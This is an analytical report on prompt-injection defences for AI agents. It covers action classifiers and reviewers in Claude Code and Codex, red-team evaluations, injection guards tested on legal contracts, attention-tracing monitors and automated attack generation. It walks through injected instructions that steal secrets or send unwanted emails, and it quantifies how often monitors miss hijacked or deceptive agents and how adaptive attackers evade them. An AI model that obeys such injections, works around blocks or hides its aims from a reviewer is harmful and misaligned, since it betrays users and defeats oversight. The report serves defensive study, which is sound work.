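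The March figures are also weak evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic describes none of the three sets as injections, and its March article gives no error rate for the input scanner. The synthetic thefts are the closest substitute, since an injection may well aim to steal data. Anthropic later commissioned a firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a test with real injections, and no attack on auto mode succeeded.

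### After a block

When the classifier blocks the upload, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal as a tool result with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic chose this partly to make false alarms tolerable, because an agent that is wrongly blocked can usually complete the task another way. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

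At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one call in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. False alarms alone could produce that figure, although Anthropic presents it as evidence that auto mode is effective. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

Letting the session continue also gives a hijacked agent another attempt. Auto mode therefore stops deciding and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempted theft had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, an agent limited to three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time, and one that made 20 attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one, but the limit still matters a great deal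 against an agent that keeps trying.

An agent that runs unattended has no user to ask. Anthropic's policy in March was to terminate such a run when it reached either limit. According to the November documentation, the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job. It also removes the automatic stop from the runs that people are least likely to be watching, so a hijacked agent can keep looking for an action that the classifier will miss.

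### Apollo Research's exercise

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, it hired the British AI safety company Apollo Research to look for such actions. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the classifier missed. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot, meant partly to establish a method for this kind of monitor testing.

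Apollo gave Anthropic successful attacks and recommendations for stopping them. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the code it was protecting, including whether a repository was public and whether there was unsaved work. Anthropic also added clearer rules about where different kinds of data could go. The original design withheld much of this context, so some of the earlier misses probably came from a lack of information as much as from poor judgement.

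Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks that Anthropic had not seen are better evidence, because the company could have corrected the classifier's misses one by one on the attacks it had seen. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 8%, so most of the improvement appears to be real. But Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty. Apollo also tested both versions on the same attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker would have looked for new weaknesses in the second version.

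The 7% also cannot replace the 17% from March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 overeager actions came from agents doing ordinary work. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Within two weeks, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published a stress test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Another outside group, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), later found in *Ajar* that auto mode permitted more unnecessary actions than four other defences.

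On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Users who had already chosen another default kept it. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through a cloud provider still had to turn auto mode on themselves. By November, it was also their default in recent versions, for sessions that a person started in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

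On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, with Enterprise organisations to follow after notice to their administrators. This takes the classifier beyond software development, but Anthropic's published error rates all come from Claude Code. Mistakes in other kinds of work can be harder to undo, since a developer can often restore a deleted file from version control but nobody can take back an email an agent has sent. The March error rates also describe an older version of the classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

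When a company runs many agents from scripts, with nobody at the keyboard, the latest versions of Claude Code start them in manual mode by default. Claude Code then blocks any action that would normally need approval, unless the company has set up another way to approve it. To let the agents work more freely, the company can write its own rules for what to allow, or switch on auto mode and accept the classifier's errors.

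## Codex's auto-review and a test of both approvers

OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex an AI approver in April 2026, a month after Anthropic launched auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives reasons similar to Anthropic's. Some Codex users turned off every restriction, some approved commands they did not understand, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules that let any Python command run. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

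OpenAI's approach relies less on a model's judgement than Anthropic's. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach, and a second model reviews only its requests to go beyond those limits.

### From the sandbox to the reviewer

Suppose the developer of the picnic-table site uses Codex to fix the date format, and the set-up guide contains the same instruction to send out the .env file. Under the standard limits described in OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can read most files on the computer but change only those in the project folder, and it has no network access.

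The agent opens the guide, edits the date code and runs the site's tests. The reviewer checks none of these steps, because the sandbox allows them. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction, it can also open the .env file. But it needs the network to send the file anywhere, so it has to ask for permission to run the command that sends it outside the sandbox.

By default, Codex would now stop and ask the developer. With auto-review on, it sends the request to a reviewer agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer also handles requests to edit files elsewhere on the computer, open a new website in Codex's browser tool, or use a connected app whose settings require approval.

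The reviewer is a second Codex agent that only judges the request. It receives the exact action and a condensed transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to get missing information, but rarely does. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage, and returns a verdict with a reason. It should deny this request for the same reason as auto mode's classifier.

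OpenAI doesn't let the main agent make this decision because it optimises that agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reason and instructs it not to reach the same result in another way. The agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. This is stricter than auto mode, which currently lets unattended agents keep working after repeated refusals.

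The developer can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. These limits make it harder for a careless developer to undo a correct block.

### What reaches the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so auto-review cut interruptions 240-fold in this snapshot, in line with OpenAI's headline figure of roughly 200. The ratio depends on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

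Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands, including many that could never reach outside the project folder. Codex's reviewer checked about 7% of actions in the snapshot. A fixed rule, which injected text cannot influence, governed the other 93%.

The drawback is that the reviewer never checks what the agent does within its limits, even if it is harmful. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that tampers with a programming tool installed in the project folder. The developer's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox, even though nobody approved the change.

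Users can also weaken the boundary with their own rules. If a rule lets every Python command run outside the sandbox, those commands also bypass the reviewer. Auto mode suspends such rules, while OpenAI's documentation advises users to write narrower ones.

Another difference is that Codex shows its reviewer the relevant tool results, which Claude Code withholds from its classifier. This lets Codex's reviewer use facts that the agent found, such as whether a code repository is public, but the reviewer may also read text written by an attacker. The extra context made Anthropic's classifier less accurate on overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues do not report whether it has the same effect on their reviewer.

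### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests from its staff's sessions and on synthetic dangerous ones. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted in OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI presumably gave up some accuracy for speed and lower cost.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in March 2026. If all those requests were harmless, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. But people approve dangerous commands too, so some of its denials may have been correct.

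The figures for dangerous requests are recall rates, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% for synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. This is higher than the 83% implied by auto mode's 17% miss rate, but Anthropic measured that rate on real incidents, which may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

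OpenAI's best-known result is a recall of 99.3% on prompt injection. This figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets, or upload data to an outside address. According to a footnote, recall was 90.2% across all the categories OpenAI tested, including destructive deletions and data tampering. That makes the miss rate 9.8% rather than 0.7%, or 14 times as high.

OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. Some of those cases may have been poor test items. But OpenAI made this judgement after seeing the results, and a user who loses a folder to an injected deletion may not consider it minor, so 90.2% is the safer figure to plan with.

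The reviewer scored 96.1% on MonitoringBench, a harder test set. OpenAI counted a session as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it, which is easier than rejecting every harmful action. The post does not say how many cases any of these tests included, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

OpenAI's recall figures measure how often the reviewer catches the harmful requests that reach it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, measured how often attacks succeeded against the whole product, including the agent's own resistance. It tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026.

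Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could irreversibly harm a real user, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for login details. The firm withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it.

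Anthropic published the attack success rates in its August article. The counts in the table follow from the percentages.

| | No approver | With the AI approver |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code** | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex** | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

Anthropic presents the result as evidence for auto mode, but the top row shows that the three Claude models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attacks without it. The drop from two successful attacks to none could easily be luck. If each of two successes were equally likely to occur with or without auto mode, both would occur without it a quarter of the time. The test is therefore very weak evidence about what the classifier adds, though it is good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks.

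Codex's results are more informative about its approver, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, followed far more of the injections. Successful injections fell from 137 in full access mode to 42 in auto-review mode, a 69% drop. The sandbox accounts for some of this drop, since full access mode removes both the sandbox and the reviewer.

Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks by 69%, from 137 to 42. If it had stopped 99.3% of them, in line with its measured recall, only one would have remained. The most likely explanation is that many harmful actions never reached the reviewer. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where an agent can give away a password by typing it into a page that is already open. Codex's own browser tool triggers a review when the agent visits a new site, but Trajectory Labs used a different browser connection, and Codex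 reviews calls to outside tools like that only if their labels or settings require approval. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic's article doesn't report how many of the 42 successful attacks the reviewer had examined. The attacks may also have been harder than OpenAI's synthetic ones.

Other tests also found a large difference between the agents. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

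### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Zero successes in a test doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

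For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%, so seeing no successful attacks would not be surprising even if the true success rate were that high.

But Trajectory Labs produced the 720 attempts by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that ignores an injection once will probably ignore the same text again. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information, so the test has only 72 observations and the bound is about 4%, or 40 successes in 1,000. Pooling the results of the three Claude models doesn't lower the bound much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

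The true rate probably lies between the two bounds. In the benchmark where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, the success rate for a single attempt was 0.2%. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would give about 3.0%, while 15 identical ones would stay at 0.2%. For Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate of 0.5% implies 7.2% if attempts are independent, and the reported figure was 5.5%. Repeated attempts in that benchmark were evidently partly correlated. The runs in the Trajectory Labs test may have been more alike, since each set of ten used a single scenario.

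The same problem affects the result for Codex. Anthropic gives no breakdown by scenario, so the 42 successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once or from as few as five that worked almost every time. If only five were responsible, a different set of 72 scenarios could have produced a very different rate.

Neither bound covers an adaptive attacker. Both describe attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against another model.

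### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic sells one of the two products and paid for the evaluation. The scenarios were withheld from Anthropic so that it couldn't prepare for them, and optimising them against a Claude model should, if anything, have made them harder for other Claude models. The settings don't obviously favour Claude either, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at a lower one. However, Anthropic published the results in an article promoting auto mode, and it might have been less eager to publish a bad result.

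The browser set-up matters more for anyone choosing between the products. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same simple connection to Chrome, which made the comparison fairer but left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard in a real deployment. That description is fair, but it is somewhat inconsistent with using the same results to promote auto mode.

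The 5.83% figure for Codex applies to one version of auto-review from July 2026. OpenAI released a new version the week before Anthropic's article appeared, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

### No guarantee from either company

Before Anthropic published the evaluation, the company's Cat Wu said in a public conversation with Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Independent researchers got past both reviewers in small trials in July 2026 and past auto mode again in August, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

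Those trials don't contradict the zero in 720, because the researchers were looking for attacks that worked on the specific products they were testing. They do show that Wu's claim was too strong. A small trial can't establish how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, but one success shows that an attack is possible.

Anthropic told the August researcher that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". OpenAI had taken the same position when it released auto-review. Its red-teaming had found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. OpenAI said it was fixing these but did not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. It also warned that auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, because the agent could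 make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes other controls that OpenAI uses internally alongside the reviewer. Administrators set limits that employees cannot override, including lists of allowed and blocked web domains, and Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar domain. Codex also logs the user's requests, the approval decisions and the results of tool calls. When security software on an employee's computer reports something unusual, another AI agent analyzes these logs for the security team, which decides whether the activity was an attack, an honest mistake or normal work.

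## Scanners that read what agents read

An input scanner checks what an agent reads for text that could hijack the agent, while OpenAI's reviewer and Anthropic's classifier check the agent's actions. Anthropic's March article gives no error rate for Claude Code's scanner, so the best evidence of how well scanners work comes from tests of other products and designs.

### Small classifiers and general models

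The scanners that need the least computing power are small language models, often called guards, that developers train only to detect injections. They learn from examples of texts that contain injections and texts that don't. The guard gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alarm if the score passes a cut-off, usually 0.5. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) cites a guard that takes about 0.02 seconds per text, while a general language model running on a local computer can take several seconds.

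Many guards can read only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the software splits a long document into chunks, scores each one and flags the whole document if any chunk's score passes the cut-off. Longer documents therefore trigger more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of harmless 13-chunk documents.

The alternative is to ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. This needs no special training, but the results depend heavily on the model. Wu and Maslowski gave the same instructions to three small models. Google's Gemma 3 12B recognised 96% of about 5,000 injected emails from a public contest, but it passed only 58% of 330 harmless texts that contained words common in injections. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini passed 99% of the harmless texts but recognised only 17% of the emails. The researchers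 also had one copy of the model argue that a text was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. With Gemma, this raised the share of harmless texts passed from 58% to 74% but lowered detection from 96% to 74%. All three models are now old, and the researchers had refined their instructions on Gemma alone, so the exact rates matter less than the trade-off between catching injections and passing harmless texts.

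### Eleven guards on legal contracts

A company that reviews contracts with AI has to give the system documents from the other side, who may gain if the system overlooks a term. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tests how well eleven guards would protect such a system. Its authors all work at Ivo AI, and some of their test documents came from a contract-review system in commercial use.

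The researchers measured false alarms on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. To measure detection, they took 60 contracts from each collection and inserted one of nine instructions meant to change an AI reviewer's answer to a question about service levels, such as guaranteed uptime. Some instructions had the blunt style of well-known injections, and others used contract language. As a control, they inserted two harmless passages: an ordinary clause about notices, and a request that AI reviewers include the contract's date in their answers.

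Some guards give high scores even to unaltered contracts, so the researchers compared each altered contract with its own original. Their measure, paired AUC, is roughly the share of pairs in which the altered version scores higher. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect guard would score 1.

| Scanner | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Paired AUC (private / public) |
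|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtectAI v1** | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 / 0.506 |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 / 0.519 |
| **DistilBERT** | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 / 0.563 |
| **Prompt Guard 2, 22M** | 0% | 0% | 0.513 / 0.493 |
| **Prompt Guard 2, 86M** | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 / 0.656 |
| **PIGuard** | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 / 0.795 |
| **Horizon Labs** | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 / 0.888 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 / 0.969 |
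| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0% | 0% | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The first version of ProtectAI's guard flagged 4 of the 683 private contracts, and the second flagged 414. Upgrading would have added hundreds of false alarms without improving detection on these documents. The first version did no better than guessing, and the second usually scored the altered private contract lower than the original. A low false-positive rate doesn't prove that a scanner works well, either. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms because it rarely flagged anything.

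Horizon Labs trained its guard on injections in documents, and it had the best AUC of the eleven guards. But its AUC for harmless insertions was 0.833 on the private contracts, which means that much of its apparent skill was in detecting edits to the document. When its threshold was set to flag only 1% of clean contracts, it caught 38% of the injections in the private contracts and 31.5% in the public ones. Five simple search patterns for stock injection phrases caught 22% and flagged only 2 of the 683 private contracts. No guard beat those patterns on both detection and false alarms.

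### Why contracts are hard

An instruction can stand out in an email or on a web page, but less so in a contract, which consists largely of instructions. If the office manager in the picnic example hired the caterer, the contract might state that the client shall pay a deposit within 14 days, provide a power supply and, notwithstanding any other provision, pay for broken plates. Some contracts may now also contain legitimate requests to AI reviewers. A guard has to judge each instruction by its purpose, because tone does little to distinguish an injected instruction from a legitimate one.

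To test whether guards do this, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences from every combination of six purposes (five harmful and one harmless), two addressees, two verbs, three openings and seven topics. This let them change one feature of a sentence at a time. The purpose made little difference to how often most guards flagged a sentence. The best guard on this test, Wolf Defender, flagged the harmful purposes 28 percentage points more often than the harmless one, compared with 98 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Horizon Labs' guard flagged the harmless purpose slightly more often than the harmful ones.

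The wording mattered far more. A stock injection phrase at the start of a sentence pushed most guards' scores close to the maximum. The legal phrase "notwithstanding any other provision hereof" had nearly the same effect on ProtectAI v2, raising its average score by 0.463, compared with 0.464 for the injection phrase. This probably accounts for many of its false alarms. The typical contract in the study had 13 chunks, so a guard that wrongly flagged 7% of chunks would flag about 61% of such contracts if its errors were independent.

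The guards also missed instructions inside contracts that they could recognise in isolation. Given only the inserted text, ProtectAI v1 recognised three of the four blunt instructions. When those three were placed inside contracts, it flagged 2% of the contracts, because the surrounding legal text diluted the signal. The five instructions written in contract language were hard to recognise even without the surrounding contract. None of the guards that did not flag most clean contracts recognised more than two of them, so dilution was not the main problem for these instructions.

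Some guards had apparently learned to recognize particular phrases. When a different company's model wrote new instructions for the same kinds of purposes, detection by PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 dropped sharply. Heimann and colleagues report that Liu found a similar problem in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), where detectors for agents' tool results responded to the form of the text rather than to the injection in it.

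A buyer can't easily solve this by picking the guard that did best in a test. When Heimann and colleagues kept the same 60 private contracts but changed the review question from service levels to confidentiality, the AUC of ProtectAI v2 rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while the AUC of another guard, deepset, fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### A language model as the guard

The two Claude models in the table, the cheaper Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.8, are general models that Heimann and colleagues instructed to check each chunk for text planted to manipulate an automated reader. The check has two parts, whom an instruction targets and what effect it would have. Both models ranked altered contracts above their originals more reliably than any guard, but Haiku also flagged the harmless request for the contract's date about 80% of the time.

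The researchers then combined the two models, so that Haiku read everything and Opus checked only what Haiku had flagged. On the private contracts, the pair caught 90% of the injections, flagged no clean contracts and no longer flagged the harmless request. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. Opus did not release any real attack that Haiku had caught, whereas the second stage of auto mode's similar two-stage classifier did release some.

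The pair does less well against three further, subtler insertions, which gave no instruction but made false claims about the review, such as that it had already happened. The guards almost never flagged these inside contracts, because nobody had trained them to. The Claude models caught some of them, and Haiku caught more than Opus, so letting Opus overrule Haiku gives up some of that protection.

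The comparison gives the language models one advantage. The researchers who wrote the injections also wrote the models' instructions, which define the kind of manipulation to look for. The guards had no such help, and a guard trained on contracts might do much better.

The Claude models' false-positive rates are also less certain than they look. The study presents them as covering every contract, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives Haiku's 1.67%, and none out of 510 gives its 5.00%. Those rates do match one and three contracts out of 60. If the researchers ran the models on only 60 clean contracts from each collection, Opus's false-positive rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The researchers did not measure how long the checks took.

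### AgentWatcher

A contract guard has to search a whole document for an injection that may be a single sentence. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shortens the search by waiting until the agent proposes an action, then checking only the text that seems to have caused it. The agent has already read the injection by then, but the software can still stop the action.

Suppose the email agent has read the caterer's message and now asks to send out the seating plan. AgentWatcher gives a separate model the manager's request, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. As the model processes this text, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. AgentWatcher scores each token in the emails by averaging the weights that connect it to the tokens of the proposed action, across all the model's layers and all the sets of weights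 in each layer.

Scores for single tokens are noisy. A word in the injection may have a low score while the full stop after it has a high one, because models tend to gather information about a passage at such points. AgentWatcher therefore averages the scores over every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest-scoring run, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It does this three times without overlap, which leaves at most 630 tokens to check. This method is less likely than fixed chunks to cut an instruction in half.

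A second model, the monitor, then receives these passages, a short summary of the manager's request, the proposed action and a list of rules. Ten general rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that tries to take control away from the original task. Further rules for agents describe what doesn't count, such as an instruction the agent must follow to do what the user asked. The monitor gives a brief reason, answers yes or no, and quotes any injection it finds. A person can check the quotation, unlike a bare score from a guard.

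One of the rules for agents looks risky because it treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should not count instructions in that email as an injection. This prevents false alarms when the email explains how to do the job. But the source may be hostile, for example when the user asks the agent to review a contract that the other side wrote.

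Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on 200 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading injected text. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Two types of attack each succeeded 22% of the time without a defence, and 1% and 0% with AgentWatcher. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. With Meta's Prompt Guard, the attacks still succeeded 13% of the time, and the agent completed only 40% of its harmless tasks. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 31% to 2%.

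Tracing the text contributed less to this than the design suggests. When Wang and colleagues skipped that step and gave the monitor everything the agent had read, the AgentDojo attack rates stayed at 1% and 0%. A version of the monitor without special training did nearly as well, at 2% and 0%. Most of the protection on AgentDojo evidently came from a language model applying written rules. Tracing helped more on some long documents. In a test on long computer code, it reduced one type of attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

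On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, the monitor still flagged some harmless instructions. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one case, the user wanted a pencil set, and the monitor flagged an email from a friend asking her to buy a light bulb through the friend's account. An attacker could send a similar email, so the monitor would need to know more about the friend to judge the request correctly.

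Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. At that speed, checking every step of a task with 100 tool calls would add almost 14 minutes. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running it only before risky actions.

### Judging the text or the action

AgentWatcher's rules require an alarm whenever the passages contain an injection, even if the agent ignored it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect when an agent had obeyed an injection.

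The prompt injection part of their benchmark has 2,828 records of agents at work, which the researchers built from AgentDojo runs. Every record includes injected text in a tool result. In 1,881 of them the agent carries out the attacker's task, and in the other 947 it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. To pass, a monitor must flag only the first group.

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 4 26B model with several sets of instructions, along with two general safety guards, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. In the table, AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random hijacked record above a random harmless one. The last column shows results when each monitor can flag up to 10% of the harmless records.

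| Monitor | AUC | Hijacked records caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the conversation, judges its overall intent** | 0.521 | No usable cut-off |
| **Reads the conversation, judges the agent's latest action** | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| **Reads and judges only the agent's latest message** | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| **Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges those** | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| **Llama Guard 4** | 0.803 | 49.1% |
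| **Qwen3Guard** | 0.634 | 24.2% |

The first two monitors use the same model and can read the same conversation. Asking about the agent's action instead of the overall intent improved the result from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. The first monitor could not meet the 10% limit because even its strictest cut-off flagged 63% of the harmless records.

The first monitor did notice injections, and it gave both groups high scores because both contained one. Those alarms would be correct for a company that wants to clean its documents, but useless for one that wants to know which of its agents an attacker controls. The result supports using action reviewers to find those agents. The two safety guards were poorly suited to that task because their lists of harms have no category for prompt injection.

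The monitor's size also mattered. Of four Qwen3.5 models that judged the agent's latest action, the smallest (2 billion parameters) caught 46% of the hijacked records and the largest (27 billion) caught 99.8%.

The near-perfect results probably overstate how well these monitors would work in practice. In the hijacked records, the agent says what it will do for the attacker before doing it, and the monitors can read this. A real agent might act without comment, and auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's prose. Also, a single Gemma model wrote both the agent's side and the tool results after the injection in every record.

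The 10% limit is generous too, since it lets one harmless record in ten raise an alarm. Pramod and colleagues also tried a 2% limit on the three main Gemma monitors, for prompt injection and a second kind of misuse. Five of the six pairings of monitor and misuse had no usable cut-off. The monitors' scores bunched at the top of the scale, so a stricter cut-off could not separate the worst cases from the suspicious ones.

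### Attackers who adapt

All of these results come from attacks that did not adapt to the scanner. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks.

Wang and colleagues cite that work and include adaptive attacks in their evaluation. They wrote four kinds of text aimed at both the agent and AgentWatcher's monitor, and used two automated methods that revise an attack based on how both models respond. The automated attacks succeeded 60% and 55% of the time without a defence, and 8% and 6% of the time against AgentWatcher. The handwritten attacks succeeded 21% to 28% of the time without a defence, and 3% to 9% of the time against AgentWatcher. Ordinary attacks on the same data succeeded at most 3% of the time against AgentWatcher, so in the worst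 cases adaptive attacks succeeded roughly two to three times as often.

That is a good result for a scanner, but the test was narrow. It used a code-completion task rather than an agent with tools, and no skilled person spent days looking for a weakness. Wang and colleagues say that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

Other recent tests are more limited. Heimann and colleagues used new injections to check whether guards had memorised certain phrases, but did not revise any injection after a guard caught it. Pramod and colleagues include only an exploratory study of monitors under pressure from an attacker, and they warn that a good score on their benchmark does not show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate attacker.

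The eleven guards in the contract study have a further weakness against such an attacker, because anyone can obtain the models and run them privately. A dishonest counterparty could revise and retest a clause on its own computer until the guard passed it. The reviewing company would receive only the final version, without the failed attempts that might have exposed the attacker.

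## OpenAI's automated attacker and training on its findings

An attacker can keep revising a contract clause until a guard passes it, and the company that owns the agent can test revisions the same way first. Security teams call it red teaming when they attack their own system to find its weaknesses. In automated red teaming, a model writes the attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf.

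### The loop for Atlas

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. Its goal might be to get a browser agent to send an email that the user never asked for. The attacker drafts an injection and passes it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would behave if it read that text. The simulator returns the agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning, which the attacker uses to revise the draft. It repeats this process several times before choosing a final version.

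The record is more useful than a verdict of success or failure because it shows which failed injections the agent almost obeyed, and those are worth refining, while the ones it ignored are not.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the planted email while working and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says some of its attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and that some attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

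OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to ignore these injections and continue with the user's task. This training prioritizes attacks that still work. Its engineers also study how each attack succeeded and adjust the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards. The attacker then searches for weaknesses in the updated agent. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can add that technique to this process.

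In response to one class of attacks found this way, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post gives no attack success rate from before or after that update, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped.

### Who finds an attack first

OpenAI argues that it can stay ahead of outside attackers because it has full access to its own models, knows its defences and has a lot of computing power. Outsiders also never see the agent's full reasoning, so they revise their attacks with less information.

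In the same post, OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. This is consistent with its stated aim of making attacks harder and more expensive. Finding an attack first helps against that attack and similar ones, but not against approaches the search missed.

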